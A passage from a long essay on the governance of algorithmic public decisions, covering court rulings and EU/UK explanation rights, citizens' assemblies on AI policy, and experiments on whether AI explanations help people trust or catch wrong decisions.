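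The standard suits the teachers' case because a person had written the software to apply a rule, using a ranking and a list of preferences, even if the result was confusing. The patterns in the housing model never came from a legal rule, so it is unclear what an official would translate them into. Read strictly, the standard would bar the agency from using the model to make decisions.

Secrecy was also the main problem in the Dutch case on SyRI, a system that combined data from several government bodies to identify people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. A match produced a risk report, which could lead to an investigation. Parliament had authorised the system by statute. The government kept the risk model and its indicators secret, partly because it feared people would change their behaviour to avoid detection.

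In February 2020, the District Court of The Hague found that the legislation behind SyRI, a Dutch government system for detecting fraud, violated the right to respect for private life under the European Convention on Human Rights. The court accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim, but it could not verify the government's description of how SyRI worked. The government did not always tell people that a report about them existed, and they could not easily defend themselves against one or find out how the system had used their data. The judges were also concerned about discrimination, since officials had used SyRI only in poorer neighbourhoods. The government did not appeal.

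The SyRI court held that the law's safeguards were too weak for such a large intrusion into private life. It did not require every resident to understand the risk model, and a law with more disclosure or independent checking might have survived. Still, the case shows that a parliamentary vote does not settle whether people can be subjected to a secret system.

American judges have accepted much more secrecy. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered COMPAS, a tool that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to two charges connected with a drive-by shooting but denied taking part in the shooting itself. COMPAS rated him a high risk, and the judge mentioned this when sentencing him to six years in prison. Northpointe, the developer, would not reveal how the tool weighed its inputs.

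Loomis argued that he could not challenge the score's accuracy because the way it was calculated was secret. The court replied that he could check his own answers and the public records used to calculate it. The trial judge had also cited other reasons for the sentence. The court allowed judges to keep using COMPAS, but not to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and not as the determining factor in a sentence. Reports that contain a score must warn judges that the method is secret, that the score describes groups of offenders, and that some studies have raised concerns about how the tool classifies minorities.

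Judges who read these warnings know to be cautious but not how cautious, because the warnings don't indicate how far a particular score might be wrong. Justice Shirley Abrahamson wrote separately that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS had been a significant problem in the case. The court had turned down Northpointe's request to submit a brief. The ruling relies on the judge to give the score no more weight than it deserves, but neither the judge nor the defendant can know how much that is.

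### European rights to an explanation

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. It also entitles people subject to such decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers disagreed for years about whether this meant explaining the system in general or the particular decision.

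The European Court of Justice largely settled the question in February 2025. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a ten-euro-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found her credit standing too poor. According to SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026), the court held that Dun & Bradstreet had to describe "the procedure and principles actually applied", so that she could understand which of her data it had used and how. Neither handing over the algorithm nor describing every computational step would meet this requirement.

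The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how much a change in her data would have changed the result. Pamuk criticises this kind of counterfactual explanation. The court also ruled that a company that wants to withhold information as a trade secret must show it to a regulator or a court, which then weighs the secret against the person's right to know. The regulator or court may therefore understand part of the explanation on her behalf.

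The customer's credit score came from one company and the refusal from another. According to the Defender of Rights, the court had already ruled in a case about a German credit agency that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the bank that receives the score relies heavily on it. So the housing agency could not avoid the GDPR just by having a caseworker sign each refusal. If she has four minutes per file and nearly always follows the score, a court might well treat the score as the decision.

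Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also gives people a right to an explanation, whether or not the decision was fully automated. It covers decisions that rely on the output of certain high-risk AI systems and significantly affect a person in a way she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can ask the organisation using the system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The high-risk category includes systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits, so it would probably include the housing model.

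The right has little practical force so far. Most of the Act has applied since 2 August 2026, and the timetable in *Article 113* makes no exception for Article 86. But legislators agreed this year to delay the rules that define high-risk systems of this kind until 2 December 2027. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) attributes the delay partly to missing technical standards, which the European standards bodies were originally due to deliver in April 2025. Until the definitions apply, an applicant probably cannot hold anyone to Article 86.

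Even then, Article 86 will not entitle the mother to know how the model works internally. An agency could tell her that the model ranked her application, that the cut-off was 70, and that her income and phone contract counted most. That is more than her refusal letter contained, and she could use it to spot a missing eviction notice, but she still could not tell whether the ranking was sensible.

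### Rights that few people use

The Defender of Rights received few complaints about algorithms in French public services. People usually complained about the outcome of a decision, and its report suggests this is because they cannot see how an agency reached the decision, or even that it used automation. A right to ask for an explanation is of little use to people who do not know an algorithm was involved. The small number of complaints is therefore poor evidence that the systems work well.

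The report also questions how much humans contribute to decisions that agencies call "partially automated". French family benefit offices, for example, assign risk scores to recipients, and the scores influence whom the offices investigate. An official may make the final decision about a family, but a fully automated step has already put the family under suspicion, and rules that apply only to the final decision don't cover that step.

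The UK has the same problem. *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* (Huq, 2026) describes the safeguards that the UK GDPR has required for significant, solely automated decisions since 5 February 2026. People have a right to receive information about the decision, put their case, have a human intervene and contest the result. But these safeguards do not cover decisions with meaningful human involvement, even if AI strongly influenced them. An agency can therefore reduce its duties to applicants by adding a human to the process.

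British courts may be able to fill part of the gap with an older rule. The Tameside duty, named after a 1976 case about school reorganisation, requires a public official to take reasonable steps to find out what she needs to know before deciding. An official who signs whatever a model recommends without asking how reliable it is may have failed in that duty. Much like the warnings in *Loomis*, the duty would require her to understand the model's limits rather than its workings, but she would have to find out those limits herself.

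In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (September 2026), the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights concluded that existing law does not adequately protect people. It reported that people are often unaware that AI is affecting them, that no single body coordinates regulation, and that some people who suffer harm will get no redress. It also objected that developers can pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems, even though those organisations are often less able to find faults. The housing agency is in this position because it bought a model it cannot explain.

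The committee's summary, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), adds that the mere presence of a "human in the loop" is not meaningful involvement. It calls for a new law and a regulator that can impose sanctions. *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (Rijo, 2026) reports that organisations using AI with significant effects would have to disclose this and give a "full and comprehensible explanation" of what they use it for. Because that duty concerns the system's purpose, it would help residents understand what the agency had delegated, but a refused applicant would need the separate rights to learn about her own case.

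### Who has to understand what

The rulings and statutes differ both in what they require people to understand and in who has to understand it.

| Ruling or statute | What people must be able to understand | Who must be able to understand it |
|---|---|---|
| Bundesverfassungsgericht, voting machines (2009) | Whether the machines recorded and counted the votes correctly | Any citizen, without expert knowledge |
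| Conseil constitutionnel (2018) | How the algorithm processed one person's case, in detail | The agency, which must be able to explain it to that person |
| Italian Council of State (2019) | How the algorithm works, translated into a legal rule | The people affected and the judge |
| SyRI (2020) | How the system uses personal data and identifies suspects, at least well enough to check it | The people affected and the court |
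| *State v. Loomis* (2016) | The tool's general limits, and the accuracy of the defendant's own data | The judge for the limits, the defendant for the data |
| Dun & Bradstreet (2025) | Which personal data the firm used, and how | The person affected, with a regulator or court examining any trade secrets |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The AI's role and the main elements of the decision | The person affected, if she asks |

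The German court's standard of understanding applied to the most people, but it was simple. A voter meets it if she can read her own ballot and watch a recount, even if she doesn't know what a microprocessor is. The Italian court required a much fuller account of the software, and could do so partly because it expected only the teachers and a judge to need it.

Most of these rules help only after a decision has gone against someone. The housing agency's other residents, who pay for the model and may need it one day, could not use any of the individual rights to find out what "urgent need" now means. They depend on legislators and councillors to ask before the agency buys the model, as the German court required parliament to do before anyone voted by computer.

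## Can a citizens' assembly understand AI on everyone's behalf?

The councillors who should question the housing agency before it buys a model also have to deal with schools, buses and re-election. A citizens' assembly would give the job to about forty residents, who could spend several weekends on this one subject. If they understood what the model is for and how it might go wrong, other residents might be able to rely on them instead of studying it themselves.

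### How an assembly works

Organisers usually begin by inviting thousands of people at random. Those willing to take part give details such as their age, sex and education, and a second lottery, stratified by these details, picks members so that the group resembles the population. If 30% of the city's adults have a degree, graduates get 12 of the 40 seats, even if they sent in half the replies.

The members receive a briefing written for laypeople. They hear from experts and from people the decision would affect, and they can question both. They then discuss the options in small groups, with a facilitator who stops anyone from dominating. Finally, they vote on recommendations and write a report.

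A citizens' jury is a smaller version of a citizens' assembly, often with 12 to 25 members. Deliberative polls, which the political scientist James Fishkin devised, may have several hundred. Participants answer the same questionnaire before and after the discussions, so researchers can measure what they learned and how their opinions changed. Fishkin and colleagues have usually found that participants know more about the subject afterwards.

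### Why anyone else might rely on it

In 2012, the political scientists Michael MacKenzie and Mark Warren argued that an assembly can act as a "trusted proxy" for people who lack the time to study an issue. Its members have heard the evidence, and they are ordinary residents with no party or business to protect. A voter therefore has some reason to think the members know more than she does and want roughly what she wants. Lupia and McCubbins set the same two conditions for when an uninformed listener can believe a speaker.

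MacKenzie and Warren's main example is from British Columbia, where 160 randomly chosen residents spent much of 2004 studying electoral systems and recommended a new one. In a referendum the next year, 57.7% of voters supported it, just short of the 60% it needed. Many of them knew little about the proposed system, but some trusted the assembly because its members were people like themselves. In a second referendum in 2009, support fell to 39%, possibly because fewer voters remembered the assembly by then.

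Oregon has used small panels to inform voters more directly. A panel of about two dozen citizens studied a ballot measure for several days and wrote a short statement of its findings for the official voters' pamphlet. In an experiment during the 2010 election, John Gastil and colleagues found that voters who read a panel's statement knew more about the measure than those who did not. These voters learned from the panel's work but still made the decision themselves.

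Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, would let assemblies do more than advise. In *Open Democracy* (2020), Landemore argues that a randomly chosen group has more varied experience than a parliament, which helps it notice problems, and that a lottery gives everyone an equal chance of holding power. Citizens could submit proposals to the assemblies and call referendums. Landemore accepts that a lottery alone does not authorise an assembly, so a majority would have to approve the arrangement. Residents would then need to understand how the assembly works and what it may decide, which is much easier than understanding a machine-learning model.

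### Thirty-six people on whether AI should explain itself

*Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) describes two British juries that considered whether AI systems should explain their decisions even if this makes them less accurate. Each jury had 18 members and met for five days in February 2019, one in Manchester and the other in Coventry. The organisers chose the jurors from 451 applicants, most of whom had answered an advertisement on a job website, and paid them £500. They matched the jurors to the census and also tried to match their views on automated decisions to those in a national survey, so that neither enthusiasts nor sceptics would be overrepresented.

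The jurors considered four uses of AI: diagnosing strokes, matching donated kidneys to patients, shortlisting job applicants, and predicting whether offenders would reoffend. For each, they chose among three systems. The first was less accurate than a human expert but provided a full explanation of its decisions. The second was as accurate as an expert and showed which factors mattered, but not how. The third was more accurate than any expert but provided no explanation.

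| Use | Full explanation, least accurate | Partial explanation | No explanation, most accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke diagnosis | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Kidney matching | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Job applications | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Criminal justice | 15 | 13 | 8 |

In the medical cases, jurors thought mainly about saving lives and not wasting kidneys. Some pointed out that stroke patients seldom ask how a doctor reached the diagnosis. For jobs and criminal justice, jurors wanted explanations that would help people improve their prospects and let others find bias in the system. Many also doubted that a machine alone could judge something as complicated as a person's likelihood of reoffending.

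The study reports no test of the jurors' knowledge before and after, but their reasons suggest they understood a good deal. For example, they noticed that a kidney transplant system might underestimate how much very ill patients would benefit, because such patients rarely receive transplants and the system would have little data on them. This is a real statistical problem, and the jurors could discuss it without knowing how the software worked.

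It is less clear what the jurors would have thought of the housing model. Housing support is scarce, like donated kidneys, and nearly all the jurors accepted an unexplained decision about kidneys. But they seem to have thought mostly about the patient who receives the kidney and mainly needs to know that there is a match. The mother who was refused help with her rent is more like a patient who was passed over. She is also like a rejected job applicant, for whom most jurors wanted at least a partial explanation.

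van der Veer and colleagues conclude that the law should not require explanations in every field regardless of circumstances. Britain's data protection regulator, which helped to pay for the juries, used the results when it wrote guidance with the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for AI. The guidance tells organisations to take the context into account when they explain AI decisions.

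People may reach a similar view without five days of discussion. In *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence*, survey participants read short definitions of accuracy and explainability, then used a slider to trade one off against the other in five applications. They valued explanations but put accuracy first. So the juries' most useful contribution may be their reasons, which a regulator can apply to cases the jurors never discussed.

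### Assemblies that advise governments on AI

Snohomish County, north of Seattle, has held what the National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly on AI* calls the first American civic assembly on AI policy. The county council voted 3–1 to convene it, according to The Herald's *Help the county write rules for AI’s robots*. The question for its members was how their local government should use AI.

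The organisers posted 15,000 invitations and delivered about 250 more by hand to social service organisations and care providers, to reach people without a permanent address. Barrett and Greene report that the organisers selected 40 residents, most of whom took part. *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (Sanford, 2026) gives the final number as 29. The members worked for about 40 hours over three weekends, according to Mehr Demokratie's *Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines for local government*. They discussed bias, accuracy and the environmental effects of data centres, and approved 35 of more than 50 proposals, as New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* reports. In July, the council formally recognised their work (Richmond, 2026, *Snohomish County Council recognizes civic assembly’s work on AI*). It has said it will consider adopting the recommendations into law.

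In Taiwan, a citizens' assembly's recommendations have led to legislation. In 2024, scammers were using AI-generated advertisements in which well-known people, such as Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang, appeared to promote investments. Audrey Tang, then the digital minister, had the government send 200,000 text messages to random numbers asking what should be done. Thousands volunteered, and a stratified lottery picked 447, who met online in 44 groups of about ten. Tang says that an AI system summarised the discussion, limited interruptions and encouraged quiet people to speak, and that only ideas everyone in a group could live with went forward.

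According to Tang, 85% of the participants supported the measures, which included making platforms liable for losses from certain deepfake advertisements. Parliament passed a law with support from several parties, and by 2025 advertisements impersonating people had fallen by 94%. These are the organiser's own figures, and the fall in scams is better evidence that the law worked than that an assembly was needed to write it. The participants were also deciding how to regulate companies, which is easier to understand than whether an opaque model should decide who gets housing support.

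Other panels have achieved less so far. During its presidency of the EU's Council in 2024, Belgium asked 60 randomly chosen residents to discuss AI over three weekends. The EU's governments and parliament had already agreed on the main content of the AI Act, so the panel came too late to shape it. In November 2026, about 150 people from all 27 member states finished a three-month panel on democracy that also covered AI. They gave 23 recommendations to a Commission vice-president, as the European Commission's *Commission welcomes European Citizens' Panel recommendations on Democratic Resilience* reports.

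Companies have held deliberations too. Landemore's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* describes one that Meta ran in 2022 with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, in which nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries discussed harassment in virtual reality. Meta later ran two more on generative AI, each with over 1,000 participants. In 2025, the Stanford lab announced a forum on AI agents with several companies, including Meta. A company can learn from these forums what informed users would accept, but users cannot vote the company out if it ignores their views.

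### Consultations that anyone can join

In May 2026, California invited every resident to join an online consultation on AI called Engaged California. Newsroom America's *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026) lists the three themes that drew the most support: holding AI companies responsible for harm, protecting people and the environment from AI's demand for resources, and setting rules for its safe use. The governor's office said the report would help guide policy. Some measures it mentioned, such as the state's frontier AI transparency law, predated the consultation.

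Tang has called the programme a "listening practice", in a conversation published by archive.tw (2026). That is a fair description, and it is also the main way the programme differs from an assembly. Participants select themselves, and nobody has to hear the other side before giving an opinion. A very large response does not correct for self-selection. If 40% of residents are worried about AI and are twice as likely to respond as others, they will make up 57% of the responses whether a thousand people reply or a million.

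The Carnegie Endowment (2026) suggests a way to combine the two formats: tens of thousands of people would still meet in small groups, and AI would summarise their discussions. Many more citizens could then deliberate, but someone would have to check the summaries. Otherwise, an AI system would be reporting what the public thinks about AI, and few people could tell whether it had done so fairly.

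Landemore proposes a similar process for the whole world, in three stages. First, chatbots would ask hundreds of millions of users what they want from AI, and AI models would draft principles from the answers. People would then revise the draft through online deliberation. Finally, assemblies in as many countries as possible, with referendums where they can be held, would lead to a global assembly that could replace the earlier text. Landemore concedes that the first draft would have limited legitimacy, because chatbot users do not represent humanity and the models have values of their own. If the later stages don't happen, a text that AI companies' models wrote might remain in use for lack of anything better.

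### A global assembly on the pace of AI

Landemore, Tang and Andrew Sorota had already called for a global assembly on AI in 2023. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, published in September 2026, Landemore and Tang give such an assembly a more specific purpose. AI companies are racing each other, and so are the United States and China. American companies and officials use the race with China as their main argument against binding rules at home. Landemore and Tang think each race is a "stag hunt", a game named after a story by Rousseau. A group of hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts, but each can catch a hare alone. They would all prefer the stag, so a hunter leaves only if he expects someone else to leave first.

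To see how this works, suppose the results for one company are worth the following to it:

| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Company slows down | 4 | 0 |
| Company races | 3 | 2 |

If the company knows that its rival will slow down, it should slow down too, because slowing down is then worth 4 and racing is worth 3. If it knows that the rival will race, it should race. When it isn't sure, it should slow down only if it thinks the chance that the rival will do so is more than two in three. If that chance is *p*, slowing down is worth 4*p* and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), and these are equal when *p* is 2/3. So nobody has to force the company to slow down if it has good evidence that its rival will.

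Landemore and Tang think such evidence requires verification and a witness all sides believe. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to let independent evaluators see inside their systems, but the companies engage these evaluators and define the risk thresholds themselves. Rival companies have little reason to trust the results, and rival governments have even less. A citizens' assembly that represented humanity and was independent of companies and governments could be a more credible witness to whether everyone was keeping to the agreed pace.

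The argument depends on the table's payoff of 3 for racing while the rival slows down. If that payoff were 5, perhaps because a government expected a short lead in AI to become permanent military superiority, racing would be the better choice whatever the rival did. The game would then be a prisoner's dilemma, and no witness could solve it. Landemore and Tang assume that the lead would be temporary and might ruin everyone, including the country that held it, but leaders in Washington and Beijing may not agree.

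The assembly's members also could not inspect a frontier model themselves, but they could decide how much risk is acceptable, ask whether the evaluators had full access, and hear from evaluators who disagree. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* (2026) similarly recommends assemblies for setting values and for judging afterwards whether institutions acted properly. It leaves the diagnosis of technical incidents to specialists, because that requires speed, expertise and sometimes dangerous information. On this view, the assembly could attest to how a model was inspected, but not to the model itself. The Chinese and US governments would both still have to believe the assembly, although if seats matched the world's population, about 17 members in 100 would come from China and 4 from the United States.

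A broader campaign wants to connect local assemblies to international negotiations. Connected by Data's *Citizens' Track on AI* describes the campaign's plans for community assemblies and global deliberation, and in July 2026 the campaign sent recommendations for the United Nations' next dialogue on AI governance. According to the Social Science Research Council's *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*, the campaign warns in its white paper that without public participation, efforts to govern AI will "lack legitimacy and risk public backlash". These risks are separate, because a government might avoid a backlash by holding popular assemblies that have no influence, without strengthening its right to decide.

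### Why should people who were not there defer?

Lafont's objection to blind deference applies to assemblies because, by the end, their members' opinions no longer mirror the public's. Members resemble the population when they arrive, but they then hear evidence that others have not, and many change their minds, which is the purpose of deliberating. A resident who disagrees with the assembly cannot tell whether she would have changed her mind too or voted with the minority.

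Lafont would rather use assemblies to challenge decisions and start public debate than to decide for everyone else. An assembly might publish its doubts about the housing model and force the agency to answer them before the council votes.

The strength of the objection depends on how the members voted. The most accurate kidney system was favoured by 92% of the British jurors. If an assembly with that result is a random sample of residents, a resident who knows of nothing that sets her apart from its members can expect that she would probably have agreed with them, so her deference would not be blind in Lafont's sense. In the criminal justice scenario, the most popular system got only 15 of 36 votes. A resident who deferred to that result would more likely than not be accepting a system she would not have voted for.

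Even a large majority can be misleading if the panel is small. On job applications, 14 of the 18 jurors in Coventry chose the system with a partial explanation, while in Manchester only six did, although both juries heard the same evidence from the same witnesses. If 60% of a county's residents would support a proposal after deliberating, a random panel of 29 will still reject it by chance about one time in seven. With 447 people, as in Taiwan, the chance is less than one in 10,000. Stratification reduces this error somewhat, but it cannot correct for differences between people who volunteer for three weekends of discussion and people who don't.

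An assembly could give people better grounds for deferring to it by publishing how each group of members voted and why. The mother in the housing case has more reason to trust a recommendation if the tenants on the panel supported it. But a panel of forty might include only five people who have ever applied for help with their rent, and she would be right not to rely heavily on five votes.

A referendum gives the final decision back to everyone. In Ireland, an assembly of 99 citizens recommended legalising abortion in 2017, and the next year 66% of voters approved the change to the constitution. Voters could use the assembly's work as much or as little as they liked. A referendum answers Lafont's objection better than any improvement to the assembly would. But referendums are expensive and suit questions that come up once in a generation, so a city cannot hold one every time a company updates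 its software.

### Who chooses the question and the witnesses?

An assembly can be fully representative and still reach the conclusion its organisers wanted. DemocracyNext's *Assembling an Assembly Guide*, written for institutions that want to run an assembly, covers how to define the issue, set the budget and decide whom to involve. In the housing case, the agency would make these choices about its own model. If it asked the assembly where to put the cut-off, the members might never discuss whether a model should choose between families at all. The question in Snohomish was much broader, but asking how a government should use AI still makes it awkward to answer "hardly at all".

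The British organisers took precautions against bias. Three people with relevant knowledge and no stake in the result checked all the materials, some witnesses argued for a position while others gave a neutral account, and the researchers who ran the juries did not analyse what the jurors said. But the medical witnesses included a patient waiting for a kidney and someone who supports people after strokes, while the other scenarios had recruiters and criminal justice experts. Van der Veer and colleagues acknowledge that this difference may have affected the votes. A rejected applicant or a former prisoner could have given the jurors a different idea of what is at stake when a decision is wrong.

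The organisers also told the jurors to assume that more explainable systems are less accurate, and chose accuracy figures that made the choice clear. But a simple model sometimes predicts as well as a complex one. If a housing agency that had never tried a simpler model presented the same choice to an assembly, the assembly could sincerely approve a trade-off that was unnecessary.

One remedy is to let members call their own witnesses and change the question. Belgium's small German-speaking region has gone further since 2019 by letting a standing council of citizens chosen by lot decide which subjects its assemblies will discuss. In the housing city, such a council could put the model on the agenda even if the agency didn't want to discuss it.

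### What if the government ignores the report?

Most assemblies can only advise, and France's climate convention of 2019–20 is the best-known example of a government not fully following that advice. President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass on the proposals of its 150 members "without filter", but he rejected some, and the government and parliament weakened many others. When the members met again to assess the response, they rated the government's use of their work 3.3 out of 10 on average.

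An elected government may have good reasons to reject an assembly's advice, because it has to find the money and, unlike the assembly, can be voted out. It is worse for a government to ignore the recommendations and still cite the assembly as proof of public consent. If forty residents approve the housing model on condition that every refused family can see a caseworker, and the council keeps the model but drops the caseworkers, the assembly has not endorsed what the city is doing. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance* similarly warns that online platforms can produce engagement without real influence unless institutions commit to using the results.

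A council could promise beforehand to accept or reject each recommendation publicly, with reasons, by a fixed date. The Belgian region's parliament has to do something like this, and the standing council tracks what happens afterwards. In Paris, members of a permanent citizens' assembly draft proposals with the city, as Claudia Chwalisz describes in the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's essay series. In 2024, the city council adopted a citizens' bill on homelessness from this process. Officials who help draft proposals can point out early what is illegal or unaffordable, but they can also try to talk members out of ideas they dislike.

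### Approving a system that keeps changing

An assembly that meets in spring may approve a housing model that the company retrains in autumn. The members could not have understood the new version, because it did not exist when they met. They can sensibly approve only what should stay the same, such as the model's purpose, the right to see a caseworker and the share of urgent cases the model is allowed to miss. If the company changes what the model predicts, or the model starts refusing disabled tenants more often than others at the same risk, the old approval should lapse.

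An assembly takes months to convene, so it is hard to use one in an emergency. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* suggests that members set the limits of emergency action in advance and review afterwards whether officials respected them. *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse* proposes parallel juries on subjects such as safety and rights, which it says could reconvene quickly as the technology changed. Members who already know the subject could meet again sooner than a new panel could start, but the European panel needed three months even with an organisation supporting it.

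Taiwan's digital ministry has held an assembly on the public sector's use of AI and, according to Tang, now holds one for each category of AI risk, drawing on people harmed by the AI systems involved. The participants together define a "social licence" for those systems to operate. Choosing participants this way gives the people most affected more influence than they would have in a sample of the whole population, where they might be a small minority, but it also makes it harder for everyone else to treat the panel as a sample of people like themselves.

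Landemore has supported a permanent global assembly that would cover AI. Members of a permanent body have time to learn, and they can check whether a government kept its promises. But the longer they serve, the less they resemble the people they represent, and the more reason companies have to lobby them. Replacing a third of the members every few months would limit both problems, but newcomers would constantly need training. Influence would then shift to the permanent staff, who know the history and choose the briefings.

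The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* criticises research on AI and democracy for concentrating on random selection and deliberation, and argues for more attention to publics that last. A tenants' union, for instance, exists before an assembly meets and after it closes. Its members can notice over several winters that families with eviction notices are being turned away, and campaign until the council responds. An assembly could discover the same problem in a weekend if someone brought it the figures, but its members would need the union, or a similar group, to tell them when to meet again.

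## Do explanations help people catch wrong decisions?

Suppose the housing agency adds a paragraph to every refusal letter, listing the details that lowered the applicant's score. The mother whose application scored 64 might understand the decision better, resent it less, or realize that nobody entered her eviction notice. Studies often treat these effects as one, but an explanation can produce any of them without the others. If it makes her content with a wrong refusal, it raises perceived legitimacy while making her less likely to contest the decision.

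### Feeling that one understands

In 2002, the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets. Participants rated their understanding lower after writing out, step by step, how the devices worked. Rozenblit and Keil called the initial overestimate the illusion of explanatory depth. According to *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, trying to explain something may expose the illusion because it forces people to recognise the gaps in their knowledge. In 2013, Philip Fernbach and colleagues found the same drop when people tried to explain how political proposals, such as a carbon emissions trading scheme, would work.

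Reading someone else's explanation can strengthen people's illusion that they understand something. *Overconfidence without Understanding*, an experiment with 102 university students, found this effect with explanations from an AI chatbot.

He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025), in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, compared how well people thought they understood an AI's advice with how they used it. They asked 306 participants to decide whether loan applicants were creditworthy, with advice from an AI that was right 70% of the time. One group saw only the advice. The other groups could also explore the reasons for it, either on a dashboard or by chatting with an assistant. One version of the assistant ran on a large language model.

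People who used the dashboard or the simpler assistants found the AI more understandable and predictable than people who saw only its advice. Those who talked to the language model spent the longest on the study, averaging 62 minutes compared with 22 for the group without explanations. But they did worse than the other groups with explanations on an objective measure of whether they understood which details mattered.

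Participants who used the language model were also the most likely to abandon a correct answer. All participants made a decision before they saw the AI's advice and could then change it. When they started with the right answer and the AI gave the wrong one, those without explanations kept the right answer 57% of the time on average, compared with 29% for those with the dashboard and 11% for those with the language model. He and colleagues suspect that the illusion of explanatory depth was responsible, although they did not test this directly.

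The council could use Rozenblit and Keil's method as a simple safeguard. Before renewing the housing model, it could ask the head of the agency to write down, without help, how an application becomes a score. She might discover that she understands less than she thought, and the councillors would learn this too.

### Acceptance that nobody has earned

Explanations seem to make people trust automated decisions more. Grimmelikhuijsen's *Explaining Why the Computer Says No* (2023) tested two kinds of openness. An algorithm is accessible if outsiders can inspect it, and explainable if people can learn in understandable terms why it produced a result. Participants read about either a refused visa or a suspicion of welfare fraud, where officials have more discretion than they do over visas.

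Explainability increased trust more than accessibility did, and some of the extra trust extended to the human official. But the effects were inconsistent across the two scenarios. FORRT's *Explaining Why the Computer Says No*, an entry in an online record of replications, reports that Fang and colleagues repeated the study in 2025 with mixed results. They confirmed that explanations increase trust, but found that access to the algorithm matters too.

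Two Swedish researchers argued in 2020 that a government that wants public acceptance should justify its decisions rather than make the whole process transparent. It should tell people what it decided, why, and who is responsible, when it designs a system and again when it uses one. If it published every meeting, dataset and line of code, most people could not find the parts that mattered, and some would suspect that the real code was elsewhere. If the public were watching, officials might also avoid asking the "stupid" questions they need to ask about unfamiliar technology. A short justification lets citizens respond if something looks wrong, and they don't have to monitor everything.

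This resembles Pamuk's system-level justification, but Pamuk wants to give citizens more power to challenge a system, while the Swedish researchers ask what would make people accept it. The researchers concede that officials might invent better reasons after the fact. In response, they cite research showing that lobbyists in the European Union argue in fairly respectable terms even in private, so public and private reasons may not differ much. This offers limited reassurance if a language model writes the public reasons.

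An explanation may not have to be good to increase trust. *Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems* (2025) reports two representative survey experiments, with 717 and 1,005 participants, on a mock version of a system that the Dutch police use. In the first experiment, explaining the procedure, the reasons or both made people trust the system more and follow its recommendation more often. This may be because people appreciate the government's effort to explain, whatever the explanation says.

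In a 1978 experiment, the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues had someone ask to go first at a photocopier. When the person had five pages to copy, 60% of people agreed if they were given no reason, and 93% agreed if they were told the person had to make copies, which explains nothing. When the person had twenty pages, the empty reason no longer increased agreement. People may therefore examine reasons more closely when a decision disadvantages them, as a refusal of housing support does, but this only helps if they have a way to check the reasons.

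To test whether an explanation justifies the acceptance it produces, researchers have to include both correct and wrong decisions. A useful explanation should make people more willing to accept the correct ones and less willing to accept the wrong ones. If it raises acceptance of both, it is closer to what Abiri calls "legitimacy-washing".

### Do people want AI to make public decisions?

In surveys, public support for using AI in government varies with the decision. When the Pew Research Center surveyed about 5,000 American adults in June 2025, 60% said AI should play no role in deciding how to govern the country, but around 70% would give it at least a small role in looking for fraud in benefit claims. In a 2021 survey by IE University in Madrid, 51% of Europeans favoured giving some seats in their national parliament to an algorithm, while 69% of respondents in Britain opposed it.

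*Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) describes an experiment in which 1,201 people read about AI in tax administration, welfare and bail decisions. Hearing that AI made government more efficient increased their trust in government but also made them feel that citizens had less control. When the descriptions emphasised that AI might be hard to assess, challenge or remove, trust and the sense of control fell sharply. People who support the use of AI only because they have heard it is efficient may therefore stop supporting it when they learn more.

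Attitudes to a system may also have little to do with how it works. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) reviews a study from Thailand in which trust in government AI depended largely on trust in the government. In another study it reviews, more detailed explanations made automated decisions seem fairer but did not make people more willing to use the system again. Residents might approve of the housing model because they trust the city, without knowing anything about the model's errors, or reject a model that works well because they distrust the city. Neither opinion would help the council find out whether the model is turning away the wrong families.

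### Catching the machine's mistakes

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people assessed used-car prices with help from an AI that was right 75% of the time. Explanations increased how often participants followed correct advice, from 69.9% to 74.6%. But participants rejected wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% of the time with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

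Participants' overall accuracy still improved, from 62.4% without explanations (0.75 × 69.9 + 0.25 × 40.0) to 65.4% with them (0.75 × 74.6 + 0.25 × 37.7). Following an AI more often raises accuracy if the AI is usually right, even for people who have become no better at spotting its errors. A housing agency that measured only how many decisions its caseworkers got right could mistake this improvement for better oversight.

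Mishra and colleagues also showed some participants the AI's separate assessments based on the car's photographs and on its specifications. When the two assessments agreed, participants who could see them rejected wrong advice 25.0% of the time, compared with 37.5% for those who could not. The researchers chose the cases so that the AI was no more accurate when its assessments agreed. Both assessments came from the same model, so their agreement was like that of Goldman's expert who only repeats what another has said.

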